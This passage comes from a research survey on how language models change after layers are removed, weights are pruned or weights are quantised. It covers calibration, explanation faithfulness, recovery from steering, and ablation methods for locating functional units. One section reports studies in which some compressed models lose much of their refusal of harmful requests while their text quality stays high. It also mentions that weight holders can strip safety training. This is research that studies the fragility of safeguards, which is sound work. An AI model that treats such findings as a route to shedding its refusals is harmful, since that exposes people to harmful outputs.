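| Code (HumanEval+) | 39 | 63 | 28 | 51 |
| Code (MBPP+) | 30 | 39 | 40 | 72 |

These percentages overstate how much MMLU performance survived, because a model that guesses scores 25% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, but close to zero on GSM8K. If we count only accuracy above guessing, the four models kept about 83%, 97%, 31% and 84% of their MMLU performance. Qwen's knowledge therefore declined as much as its mathematics. In the other three models, mathematics still declined more than knowledge, though in two of them the difference is smaller than the raw percentages suggest.

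Mistral's result on XSUM shows that summarising is not always robust. Llama is an even clearer example. After Shrestha and colleagues removed only its last two layers and it was retrained, it kept 87% of its GSM8K score but less than 4% of its XSUM score. They don't explain the difference. A model that keeps generating text after a valid answer, as Mistral did without layer 24, might lose more on a summary than on a problem whose answer is a single number.

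Training on the target task didn't close the gap in mathematics either. Before any retraining, Llama without eight layers solved 0.9% of the GSM8K test problems. After full retraining on the intact model's solutions to the GSM8K training problems, it solved at most 51.5%, while the intact model solved 79.3%. The model in the table, which lost the same number of layers but was retrained on broader material, reached 60.1%. The narrower experiment is therefore a poor guide to the most that retraining could achieve, although Shrestha and colleagues regard it as an especially favourable setting for recovery. Reinforcement learning on GSM8K after the first round of retraining raised Qwen's score from 33% to 42% of its original level.

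Even far more training may leave large deficits. Minitron's developers removed half the layers of Llama 3.1 8B and then trained the model on about 94 billion tokens. After further training by Shrestha and colleagues, Minitron solved 23.9% of GSM8K problems and was still much worse than the original model at the first-token arithmetic test. Its developers report better results after several additional stages of training, including some on mathematics and code. Wang and colleagues also found limited recovery on the hardest problems. Retraining Qwen3-8B on 10,000 reasoning examples helped it most when two or three layers were missing, but it still fell further behind the intact model as both used more tokens for reasoning.

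### Confidence and explanations

A model can keep its accuracy after damage and still become less trustworthy about its own answers. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 attention blocks from five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, leaving the MLP blocks in place, and tested them on eight multiple-choice datasets. Removing eight attention blocks reduced accuracy by at most 7 percentage points in 39 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset. Some of this stability doesn't show that an ability survived. Llama 2 scored 49% both before and after the damage when classifying film reviews as positive or negative, which is about what guessing would score.

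Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy. To measure it, Tropeano and colleagues sorted answers into ten bins by confidence and computed the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, n is the total, and the other two terms are averages within the bin. If a model answers 100 questions with 90% confidence and gets 90 right, its calibration error is 0. If damage lowers its confidence to 60% and it gets 88 right, its accuracy drops by only 2 points, but its calibration error rises to 0.28.

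Removing attention blocks worsened calibration in 31 of the 40 combinations. In 30 of the 40, calibration error fluctuated in ways that accuracy did not. These 30 included every combination on sentiment analysis but only a third of those on question answering. In the Qwen models, calibration on sentiment tasks improved even though accuracy tended to fall. This can happen because a model that gives both options 50% and is right half of the time is perfectly calibrated.

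The explanations in this study are estimates of how much each input token contributed to an answer, not reasons written by the model. Two standard methods, LIME and Kernel SHAP, produce these estimates by altering the input and measuring how the model's confidence changes. An explanation is faithful if the tokens it ranks highest drive the answer. Comprehensiveness measures this as the average fall in confidence when the experimenter deletes the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of tokens. Sufficiency is the fall in confidence when only those tokens remain, so a lower value is better.

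Faithfulness declined in 67 of 80 combinations of model, dataset and explanation method, but more damage did not always reduce it further. On yes-or-no questions, Llama 3 8B was right 82% of the time when intact, without one attention block and without four. Its faithfulness, measured by comprehensiveness under LIME, was 0.384 when intact, 0.088 without one block and 0.342 without four. These unexplained swings did not occur on question-answering datasets with longer answers. Tropeano and colleagues suggest that a longer answer averages out noise over several tokens.

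Part of the decline may reflect the damaged model's lower confidence rather than worse explanations. Both measures are differences in confidence, so they tend to shrink as the model becomes less confident, even if the ranking of tokens is as good as before. Tropeano and colleagues acknowledge this. They also asked four people to mark the words they considered relevant in a small sample of texts. The overlap between these words and the top-ranked tokens changed little with pruning, so a reader who judged the explanations by how sensible they looked would probably not notice a problem.

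## Whether refusals and on-task answers survive internal change

An ability is something a model can do, and a disposition is something it tends to do when it could also do otherwise. Solving equations is an ability, while refusing harmful requests and keeping to the question are dispositions. A chat model that refuses to write a threatening letter can usually still write one. Developers mostly train these dispositions into a model after pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text.

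Damage can remove a disposition while leaving the abilities intact. Suppose a model's first word settles whether it refuses, and refusing scores 1 point higher than complying. The model then refuses 73% of the time, by the formula given for the ideal classifier. Damage that lowers this lead by 2 points reduces the rate to 27%, even if the model writes both kinds of reply as well as before. If the lead were 6 points, the same damage would only reduce refusals from 99.8% to 98.2%. Real models resemble this example in one respect, since Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, cites evidence that refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens of a reply. This fits the refusal basin that a single change could reach in Llama 3 8B. Kaya also notes that anyone who holds a model's weights can deliberately remove its safety training.

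A model can also keep refusing after it has lost other abilities, because a refusal takes only a short stock sentence. For example, a model that can no longer do algebra may still write that it can't help.

### Returning to the question under steering

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, tested whether models return to a question while steering keeps pushing them away from it. They asked 38 everyday questions, such as how to add fractions or organise a closet, and steered the model on every token of its answer with an unrelated feature direction from a sparse autoencoder. They excluded features that were active in normal answers to the question, and adjusted the steering strength for each feature until the model's first attempt at an answer scored about 30 out of 100 on average. Without steering, the models averaged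 88 to 92.

Another language model scored the answers and counted a new attempt only where the text explicitly started over, for example with "Wait, that's not right". An answer counted as showing endogenous steering resistance if it started over and its last attempt scored higher than its first. In one case, the researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B about probability and steered it towards body positions. Its first attempt was about standing and sitting and scored 0. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and explained probability fairly well in a second attempt, which scored 75.

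Llama-3.3-70B started over in 7.4% of 4,877 answers, and about half of these restarts improved the answer, giving a resistance rate of 3.8%. The other four models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, started over in at most 1.2% of answers and had resistance rates below 1%. Without steering, no model started over in any of 7,892 answers. The result doesn't depend on sparse autoencoders, since directions taken from Wikipedia article titles gave a rate of 3.6% in the largest model.

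The measure misses any recovery that isn't explicit in the model's output. McKenzie and colleagues tried a broader measure of gradual recovery but dropped it because a human rater often disagreed with it. They also caution that, with only five models from two families, they can't separate the effect of size from those of architecture and training. The choice of steering layer also complicates the size comparison. They steered the 70-billion-parameter model at layer 33 of 80 and Llama-3.1-8B at layer 19 of 32, so the disturbance could be counteracted in 47 later layers in the larger model but only 13 in the smaller one. They chose layer 33 partly because it gave clearer examples of recovery.

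A model's tendency to start over seems to be separate from its ability to do so successfully. When the researchers added an instruction to stop and get back on track after any digression, Llama-3.3-70B started over in 31.7% of answers, but the share of restarts that helped stayed about the same. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction also led to more restarts without raising their success rate.

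To find features that contribute to the restarts, McKenzie and colleagues paired questions with Llama-3.3-70B's normal answers to other questions. They selected 26 features whose activity differed between these mismatched pairs and the matched ones. Setting these features to zero during steering reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% of answers and the resistance rate from 3.8% to 2.8%. Setting random features with similar activity to zero gave a resistance rate of 4.2%, so the reduction seems specific to the chosen features. But about three quarters of the restarts remained.

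It is less clear whether these features detect digressions. Eighteen were more active on mismatched pairs and eight on matched ones. If they detected digressions, only ablating the first group should lower the resistance rate. On 20 new questions, the rate was 5.0% with no ablation, 3.3% with the first group ablated, 2.9% with the second and 3.8% with both. With about 240 answers per condition, that is 12, 8, 7 and 9 successful recoveries, too few to show which group matters more.

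### Does the model monitor its own activations?

A steered model might start over because it detects the disturbance in its activations, or because it reads its own text and finds it off topic. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic answers and had Llama-3.3-70B continue them without steering. The model started over in 7.0–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% when it was steered on the same questions. About 95% of the unsteered model's corrections improved the answer, compared with about 50% under steering.

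The off-topic text alone can therefore cause a restart, and steering seems to make recovery harder. The difference in restart rates may be exaggerated, because the researchers used only questions that had produced long off-topic answers and so left out questions where the steered model corrected itself early.

The text explains less of what happens after the restart, when the model has to stay on topic while steering continues. In 447 episodes, the researchers compared the relevance of three kinds of steered text. Text with no prepared opening scored 8.7, continuations of an on-topic opening from an unsteered answer scored 30.4, and the text the model had originally written after correcting itself scored 54.5. Having recent on-topic text to build on thus accounts for about half of the improvement.

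The other half could come from an internal mechanism that resists steering, but McKenzie and colleagues note that the model's own correction might be a more helpful context than a generic opening. Selection could also contribute, because an episode counts as resistance only if the second attempt was better. The score of 54.5 therefore covers only successful recoveries, while the new continuations could turn out well or badly.

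These results give little support to the idea that the model monitors its own activations. When the model corrected itself, the 26 features were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic text as in normal answers. Their activity began to change before the restart, but by then the model already had off-topic text to read. The researchers accept that the restart requires no internal monitor. They also didn't steer models towards harmful content, so the results don't show whether refusals resist steering.

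### Refusals after quantisation

Released models are often quantised, which means their weights are stored with fewer bits. This can leave refusals unchanged or eliminate nearly all of them. In *QuantiBias*, Ferrara (2026) tested compressed versions of Qwen3.6-27B with as little as 1.13 bits per weight. Every version refused 98% of directly harmful requests. Accuracy on a revised version of MMLU fell from 95.2% to 87.7% at the lowest precision, so the tendency to refuse survived better than some of the model's knowledge.

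A model can refuse steadily and still behave badly in other respects. An independent judge model found stereotypes in 24–27% of the compressed models' answers to open-ended questions, although the same models nearly always avoided the biased option in a multiple-choice test. The rate was about the same at 4 bits as at 1 bit, and Ferrara reports no comparable figure for the uncompressed model, so we can't tell whether compression caused the stereotyping.

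In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested six smaller models, of up to about 7 billion parameters, in 51 combinations of model and storage format. In nine combinations, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while a measure of text quality fell by less than 2 points or rose. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two 4-bit methods that use sample text to decide how to round the weights. Refusal rates changed by less than 3 points in the 4- to 8-bit versions in GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers.

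The largest loss, 68 points, was in Llama 3.2 1B under GPTQ. Its text-quality score rose by 8 points. Kadadekar treats this as preserved quality, but a rise that large suggests that the text had changed considerably.

Part of the disagreement between studies comes from how they detect refusals. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, compared detection methods on eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. In a sample that deliberately included known failures, their original keyword detector found only a third of the refusals that human annotators had identified. It missed some because they contained a curved apostrophe instead of a straight one. With a corrected detector, refusals fell by 4.7 points at 4 bits. After calibration against the human labels, harmful compliance rose by only 2.6 points.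 Individual results varied widely around the average. In SmolLM2-1.7B, the share of harmful requests not refused rose by 18.5 points at 4 bits but fell by 10.2 points at 8 bits.

### Whether the rounding error or its size matters

Kaya's study suggests another reason why the results disagree. It compares original and 4-bit versions of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, following a plan fixed before each main test. The 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-3B was more likely to continue a harmful reply once Kaya had supplied a compliant opening. Scored by an automated judge, the rate rose from 18.0% to 24.2% of requests, while Kaya's own hand labels gave a much less precise increase of 19.4 points. The 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B carried out fewer requests worded to get around refusals, 34.8% compared with 45.0% for the original. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change.

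The Llama model's refusal rate also rose by 5.7 points on harmless requests written in the same evasive style, so the model had not become better at recognising harm.

To find out whether any change of the same size would have these effects, Kaya built models with weights

W + aE

where W is the original weights and E is the rounding error. Setting a to 1 reproduces the 4-bit model, and setting it to −1 reverses every error. Kaya also made six versions of each model with random errors of the same size, some by shuffling the real errors. The table shows the change in harmful compliance, in percentage points.

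| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Real rounding error | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Reversed error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Average of six random errors | +0.4 | −1.1 |

The effect grew almost in proportion to a. Half of the rounding error made Llama 5.8 points less compliant but barely changed the model's probabilities for ordinary replies. Kaya concludes that the shift depends on the particular rounding error and not just on its size. Single random errors also had effects ranging from −7.3 to +6.5 points in Llama, so the real error may be only one of many that affect refusals. If so, two quantised versions of the same model could behave quite differently.

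Individual refusals are less stable than the overall refusal rate. In Kaya's 8-bit versions, the rate didn't change significantly, but whether the model refused changed for 3–10% of requests. Similarly, Dutta and colleagues found that answers switched between right and wrong while accuracy stayed stable.

### Refusals after pruning

Pruning tends to do more harm than 8-bit quantisation, and removing whole layers can be very harmful. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. The intact models had refused 66–97% of unsafe requests, and the pruned ones refused 29–51%. It is uncertain how much of their disposition to refuse the models lost, because the researchers detected refusals by their wording and didn't check whether the other replies were harmful,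 so nonsense from a damaged model would count as compliance.

*Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) distinguishes refusals from incoherent output in models that process images as well as text. It reports that refusal deteriorated sharply as pruning increased from 30% to 50% of the weights. At 50%, the models gave fewer harmful answers, mainly because they produced more incoherent text, so a loss of ability can look like an improvement in safety.

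Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared the feature direction associated with refusal in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B before and after compression. Its cosine similarity to the original was at least 0.99 after quantisation, but between 0.34 and 0.90 after they pruned half of the weights. They argue that this explains why quantised models stay safer than pruned ones.

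But the direction can stay almost unchanged when a model loses refusals. Kadadekar measured a similarity to the original above 0.97 in every quantised version tested, including those that had lost most of their refusals. The direction can also change with little effect on behaviour. In Chhabra and Khalili's data, two pruned versions of Llama 2 had similarities of 0.35 and 0.34. The first complied with 17% of plain harmful requests and the second with 60%, compared with 16% for the intact model. Part of the low similarity may come from measuring the new directions at a different layer or token.

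### The late-training hypothesis

Refusals may be fragile because dispositions added late in training rest on fewer parts than abilities learned in pretraining, but this explanation also has to assume that the abilities have more redundancy. Without redundancy, needing fewer parts would not make a behaviour more fragile. If damage disables 1% of a network's parts at random, a behaviour that needs ten particular parts has a 90% chance of losing none of them, while one that needs 500 has less than a 1% chance.

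Kadadekar's results fit the hypothesis, since some models lost most of their refusals and still wrote good text. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that alignment training, the late stage meant to make a model safe, concentrates the weights behind harmful text into a more compact set. This is further evidence for the hypothesis because it shows that late training can make a behaviour depend on fewer parts. However, the behaviour here is the ability to write harmful text, not the disposition to refuse.

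Dhoka and colleagues' pruning results count against the hypothesis. For each score, the table shows how much of the margin above chance the models kept after pruning. The safety score rewards both refusing unsafe requests and answering harmless ones.

| | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | SmolLM2 1.7B | OLMo 2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software tools | 0% | 0% | 5% | 4% |
| Mathematics | 7% | 0% | 6% | 2% |
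| Structured output | 6% | 4% | 21% | 49% |
| Knowledge | −5% | 24% | 68% | 9% |
| Safety | 39% | 37% | 29% | 64% |
| Following instructions | 43% | 20% | 33% | 66% |

Safety and instruction following were damaged least on average, although models learn both largely after pretraining. Tool calling was damaged most, and models presumably learn it late too. The length and precision of the required answer may matter more than when the model learned the behaviour, as with the long mathematical solutions that failed after pruning. A tool call fails if one argument is wrong, while a refusal can be worded in many ways.

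An ablation test gives further evidence against the hypothesis. In the vision-language models, the refusal rate was 32.5% after ablating 30 components identified as critical to safety and 32.6% after ablating random components. This suggests that refusal doesn't rest on those 30 components, though the models had already lost half their weights, so the result might not hold for intact ones.

Refusals would also be fragile if a model only slightly preferred refusing to complying, even if many parts of the model produced that preference. Damage could then make the model refuse more or less often, as in Kaya's experiments, where one model complied more and another less. Losing parts of a refusal mechanism would more naturally explain only the increase in compliance. Instruction-following can even improve after damage. *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following* (2025) reports that narrowing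 the MLP blocks of two small Llama 3.2 models reduced their knowledge but raised their instruction-following scores to as much as 175% of the original.

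## Matching internal structure to function

Explaining a failure by damage to a refusal mechanism, or to layers that do arithmetic, assumes that the network has parts with particular functions. A part has a function in this sense if it meets three conditions:

1. Its activity tracks a property of the input or task, such as whether a noun is plural.
2. Changing the part changes the matching behaviour, such as the choice between "is" and "are".
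3. The same change largely spares other behaviours.

Some well-known findings meet only the first condition. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, tested 17 open models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They could estimate a city's latitude and longitude from the residual stream at the city's name in every model. A linear formula fitted to some cities explained 43–68% of the variance in the coordinates of others. But the experiment didn't change anything inside the models, so it doesn't show that the models use the coordinates.

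The second condition requires perturbing the parts in question and comparing the effect with that of perturbing an equal number of random parts, because any removal may do some harm. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) also selects weights proportionally from every layer, so damage to one critical layer can't account for the result.

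### Double dissociation

The third condition is harder to establish, because the same damage can affect two tasks differently even if both use the same parts. Suppose the right answer leads by 4 points on grammar questions and by 2 points on arithmetic questions. The formula given for the ideal classifier then puts the model's accuracy at 98% on grammar and 88% on arithmetic. If removing a part lowers every lead by 2 points, accuracy falls to 88% on grammar and 50% on arithmetic. The part looks specific to arithmetic, although removing it lowered both leads equally. Neuropsychologists call such a one-sided result a single dissociation.

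Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, tested whether damage to three small image classifiers reduces accuracy more on harder classes. They removed a random half of one layer at a time and compared the accuracy lost on each class with the intact network's error on that class. Harder classes tended to lose more accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.60 for Japanese characters, 0.48 for clothing and 0.26 for digits. With only ten classes per network, none of these correlations is statistically significant, so the study makes the effect plausible but does not establish it.

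A double dissociation is better evidence. In the invented example below, the intact network scores 92% on grammar and 90% on arithmetic.

| | Grammar | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Without part A | 60% | 89% |
| Without part B | 91% | 55% |

If arithmetic were simply more fragile than grammar, removing A should have harmed arithmetic at least as much as it harmed grammar. A difference in difficulty can therefore explain the second row, but not both rows.

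Even a double dissociation, in which removing part A harms grammar more than arithmetic and removing part B does the reverse, does not show that the two tasks use separate parts. The same pattern would appear if A supplied 80% of what grammar needs and 20% of what arithmetic needs, and B supplied the rest. The size of the smaller loss therefore matters as well as which loss is larger.

### Are selective neurons the important ones?

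Researchers often look for functional parts by searching for neurons that respond to one kind of input, such as pictures of cats. This is a good strategy only if such neurons matter to the network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this in image classifiers with the index

selectivity = ( μ_max − μ_rest ) / ( μ_max + μ_rest )

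Here μ_max is a unit's average activation for the class that excites it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 8 for cats and 2 for everything else has an index of 0.6. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to all classes and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

Morcos and colleagues removed each unit (in their convolutional networks, the whole output of one filter) and measured the harm. In a network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and harm was only 0.095. In networks for CIFAR-10 photographs it was −0.428, so selective units mattered less on average. Most of this negative correlation came from early layers, and there was no correlation in later layers. Removing selective units from a 50-layer ImageNet classifier did no more harm than removing others. The results were similar when they replaced the selectivity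 index with mutual information, which can also be high for units that carry information about several classes.

*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes a small digit classifier with 20 neurons in its first hidden layer and an accuracy of 94.6%. Removing one of these neurons lowered accuracy by 44.5 points and ruined the recognition of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. Removing another lowered it by only 11.6 points, with nearly all the loss on the digit 1. The network depends much more on the first neuron, even though the second is easier to interpret.

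Single removals are an imperfect measure of importance too. In the same network, removing two neurons together did more harm than the sum of the harm from removing each alone, as happens when parts can stand in for each other. In the 2020 study, Meyes and colleagues also compared the size of each neuron's activation, its selectivity, and the effect of removing it. The neurons that were most active for a class were not always the most selective for it, and neither measure matched the pattern of harm. They conclude that none of the three is enough on its own to identify important neurons. Much of this evidence comes from comparing coloured maps of the neurons by eye, so it doesn't show precisely how often the measures disagree.

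The main limitation of the selectivity results is that they cover only selectivity for whole classes. A neuron that detects fur responds to cats, dogs and bears, so it would have low class selectivity even if it responded to nothing but fur. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure selectivity for such features. Their results are evidence against "cat neurons" being especially important, but important neurons could still have definite functions.

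### Deletion and memorisation

In the same experiments, networks that memorised their training data were more easily disrupted than networks that learned general patterns. Morcos and colleagues shuffled some or all of the labels in the training data, so that a network could fit the shuffled labels only by memorising them. They then deleted more and more units at random and tracked accuracy on the training images. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy after fewer deletions, although a larger share of shuffled labels did not always mean an earlier loss. These networks were also more sensitive to random noise in their activations.

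Morcos and colleagues suggest that memorising takes up more of a network's capacity, because no pattern can summarise many examples at once. A random deletion is then more likely to remove something the network needs.

The difference also appeared without shuffled labels. Among 200 networks with the same design and CIFAR-10 training data, the five that did best on new images relative to their training images withstood deletion better than the five that did worst. Across 96 training settings, with two networks for each, the area under the deletion curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new images. An experimenter could therefore use deletion to choose between training settings without setting aside test data, at least for simple datasets.

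Dropout did not remove the difference. Networks trained with dropout on shuffled labels withstood the deletion of units up to about the fraction that dropout had switched off in training, then lost accuracy quickly. Such a network can protect memorised information by storing just enough copies to withstand dropout. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, made networks more robust to deletion at every fraction and made their units less selective.

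These are correlations in image classifiers, and a third factor, such as the learning rate, might improve both generalisation and robustness. They also concern random deletion, and tolerance of random damage doesn't imply tolerance of targeted damage. A language model can generalise well and still collapse when it loses a few critical neurons.

### Candidate units

A neuron is only one way to divide a network into parts. The table compares it with four others.

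| Unit | What the experimenter removes | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | One coordinate of a layer's activations | It may respond to unrelated inputs |
| Feature direction | The part of an activation that lies along one direction | The direction may only approximate what the network uses |
| Circuit | A set of parts and the connections between them | The result depends on the task and the ablation method |
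| Cluster of weights | A group of strongly connected neurons | Strong connections need not mean a shared function |
| Parameter component | One term of a sum that equals the weights | The same weights can be written as many different sums |

Wu and colleagues compared single neurons with directions. They made a direction for Paris, for example, by subtracting the average activation on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about Paris. The Paris direction passed their test if adding it made words about Paris more probable relative to words about Tokyo, adding the Tokyo direction had the opposite effect, and adding random directions did neither. In five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, 71–100% of 24 directions passed this kind of test. Holding the most selective neuron at a fixed activation only made the text worse.

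The strongest objection to such directions is that the result depends on the layer and strength at which the experimenter steers. Wu and colleagues chose the layer and strength using some concepts, then tested the remaining concepts. When the layer and strength were picked by hand, the share of concepts that passed ranged from 25% to 88% across the same five models, with no clear relation to model size.

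Sparse autoencoders find directions without labelled examples, so they can reveal properties that nobody thought to look for. But artificial activations built from these directions have weaker plateaus around them, which suggests that the directions may leave something out.

### Clusters of weights

If a network contained separate modules, the connections within each module might be stronger than those between modules. Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, tested this by treating neurons as the nodes of a graph and the absolute values of the weights as the strengths of its links. An algorithm divided the neurons into k clusters, X₁ to X_k, and the normalised cut, or n-cut, measured how well the division worked:

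n-cut = Σ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the links that leave cluster Xᵢ. The cluster's volume, vol(Xᵢ), is the sum of the link strengths at each of its neurons, so a link inside the cluster counts twice, once at each end. A cluster with a volume of 20 and outgoing links of total strength 5 adds 5/20 = 0.25 to the n-cut. Dividing the n-cut by k gives the average share of link strength that leaves a cluster, and a lower share means clearer clusters.

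A few large weights can make even a random network easy to divide. Filan therefore shuffled the weights within each layer and ran the algorithm on the shuffled networks as well. The main networks were MLPs with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained on images of digits or clothing and pruned to 10% of their weights. With ten clusters, 39 of the 40 trained networks each had a lower n-cut than all 320 of its own shuffled versions.

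However, the difference was small. On average, 65–71% of link strength was in links between clusters in the trained networks, compared with 73–74% in the shuffled ones. When the networks were divided into only two clusters, none of the 40 trained networks was more clustered than all of its shuffled versions. The trained networks are therefore more clustered than chance would make them, but they are far from being divided into separate modules.

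Clusters seem to form when a network learns something, whether or not it generalises. Networks that failed to learn random labels for images of pure noise were no more clustered than their shuffled versions. When Filan reduced the task to 3,000 such images, all ten networks trained without dropout memorised the labels and were more clustered than their shuffled versions. Unlike tolerance of deletion, clear clusters are therefore not a sign that a network has learned a general solution.

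To find out whether the clusters have functions, Filan compared removing a cluster's neurons from one layer with removing the same number of random neurons from that layer. Overall, removing clusters lowered accuracy more, though this did not hold for every cluster. Neurons in a cluster were also easier to activate together than random neurons. But removing a cluster did not generally harm particular classes more selectively than removing random neurons did. The clusters therefore meet the second condition better than the third, at least when the behaviours are recognising different classes.

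Another experiment counts against specialisation by type of input. Filan trained networks on a mixture of digits and pictures of vertical lines, expecting one group of neurons to handle each. If that had happened, these networks should have been more clustered than networks trained on either type alone, but their n-cuts fell between those of the other two. Clusters might still carry out steps that many classes share, which a test by class would miss.

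### Language-selective units

Language models have a wider range of behaviours to match to internal units than image classifiers do. One method comes from brain imaging, where researchers locate language areas by comparing responses to sentences with responses to lists of non-words. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) notes that ablating units found this way in language models significantly impaired their performance on language tasks. It describes ablating random units and the least active units as controls for extending the method to mathematics and social reasoning. The method selects units by their activity, which was a poor guide to importance in image classifiers.

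Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, instead ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the answer. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each problem had a near-identical alternative with a different answer, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". The score for each MLP neuron was

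attribution = ( a_original − a_alternative ) · g

where a is the neuron's activation and g is the rate at which the model's preference for the right answer changes with that activation. A neuron scores highly if it responds differently to the two problems and the answer depends on that difference.

For each task, Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% of neurons, replaced their activations with those from the alternative problems, and tested the model on the other tasks. The table gives the average loss of accuracy.

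| Neurons ablated | Same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| All task pairs | 25.9% | 2.5% |

Each domain depended most on its own neurons, which a difference in difficulty between domains can't explain. The intact models were also about equally good at all four domains, with average accuracies of 81–85%. Replacing activations with zero or the mean gave similar results. The neurons for different domains lay mostly in the same middle and late layers, so this division by domain differs from the proposed stages of inference, which occur in successive layers.

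The most serious objection is that tasks in one domain share vocabulary as well as a kind of reasoning. Physical problems mention materials, for example, and social problems mention feelings. Han and colleagues found that similarity of meaning did not fully account for the overlap between tasks. They also tested GPT-2, which represents many of these words but cannot solve the reasoning tasks, and found only a division between language and everything else. The GPT-2 control is weaker than it seems, because the attribution score measures effects on the right answer. In a model that is only guessing, the score might be mostly noise, which could make the finer divisions disappear.

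The top neurons of two tasks overlapped by 12.9% on average when the tasks came from the same domain and by 3.0% when they came from different domains, so even related tasks seem to rely largely on different neurons.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, studied circuits and reached a more cautious conclusion. They compared five models on ten tasks, half about the form of language, such as grammar, and half about its use, such as reasoning or recalling facts. Circuits for form overlapped little with circuits for use, but also little with each other. However, a circuit found for one form task could perform other form tasks better than it performed use tasks. The two studies differ in their models, tasks and units, and any of these differences might explain why Han and colleagues found a clearer division.

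The amount of damage also matters when testing whether units are specialised for grammar. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the units that responded most to grammatical differences and measured the effect on BLiMP, a test of grammatical knowledge. Ablating the top 0.5% of units had an average effect of 5.34%, compared with 0.97% for random units. Ablating the top 5% had an effect of 15.17%, compared with 12.72% for random units. The larger ablation does more damage but is much weaker evidence of specialisation, because ablating random units has nearly as large an effect.

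Ablation studies need a comparison with random units, but this comparison doesn't test whether other behaviours survive. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) located neurons in Llama 3 associated with parts of speech. Ablating the key neurons for verbs changed 46.3% of the relevant grammatical labels, compared with 4.5% for random neurons. For nouns, the figures were 22.3% and 4.9%. These results show that the chosen neurons matter, but showing that the verb neurons are specific to verbs would also require measuring how ablating them affects nouns.

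### Lesions that imitate aphasia

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) looked for sets of attention heads whose removal makes a model write like a person with aphasia. It guided the search with a classifier that distinguished aphasia-like text from ordinary speech and from the scrambled output of a broken model. Across 11 models, the search succeeded in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and aphasia type.

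Human experts agreed with the classifier's labels for 90% of the damaged models' answers, so it is unlikely that the search it guided merely found text that the classifier mislabels. But similar text doesn't show that the model and the brain produce it in the same way.

The heads also don't behave like separate parts with one function each. For a median of 83% of the heads in a lesion, restoring that head alone ended the aphasia-like speech, but the classifier labelled 80% of the resulting answers as scrambled and only 13% as ordinary. A smaller lesion can therefore do more harm than a larger one, much as cutting a single connection harmed the game-playing network more than removing the whole neuron. The aphasia-like text seems to depend on the balance between the remaining heads.

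### Different rankings, different maps

Wu and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that a map of a network's functions can depend on the method used to make it. They looked for a double dissociation between Chinese and English by ablating the neurons most important for each language and measuring how much worse the models predicted text in both. Ablating "Chinese" neurons harmed Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, but only five showed a full double dissociation, in which ablating "English" neurons also harmed English significantly more than Chinese.

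Wu and colleagues first ranked neurons by multiplying each neuron's activation by its estimated influence on the prediction. They then ranked neurons in nine models by how differently they responded to Chinese and English. With this second ranking, the Chinese and English results were each significant in seven models. Wu and colleagues describe this as a reversal of the earlier asymmetry, but because the counts are equal, it seems to have mostly disappeared.

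Under the first ranking, when the two differences are added together, each language's neurons mattered more to that language than the other language's neurons did in all 17 models. The models therefore seem to have some language-specific structure, but the experiments don't support a clean division into a Chinese part and an English part. One possible reason for the asymmetry is that Chinese is more fragile in these models, which would make it look easier to localise. These results don't refute Han and colleagues, who separated language from reasoning rather than one language from another, and whose results held under several ablation methods.

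### Sparse circuits and parameter components

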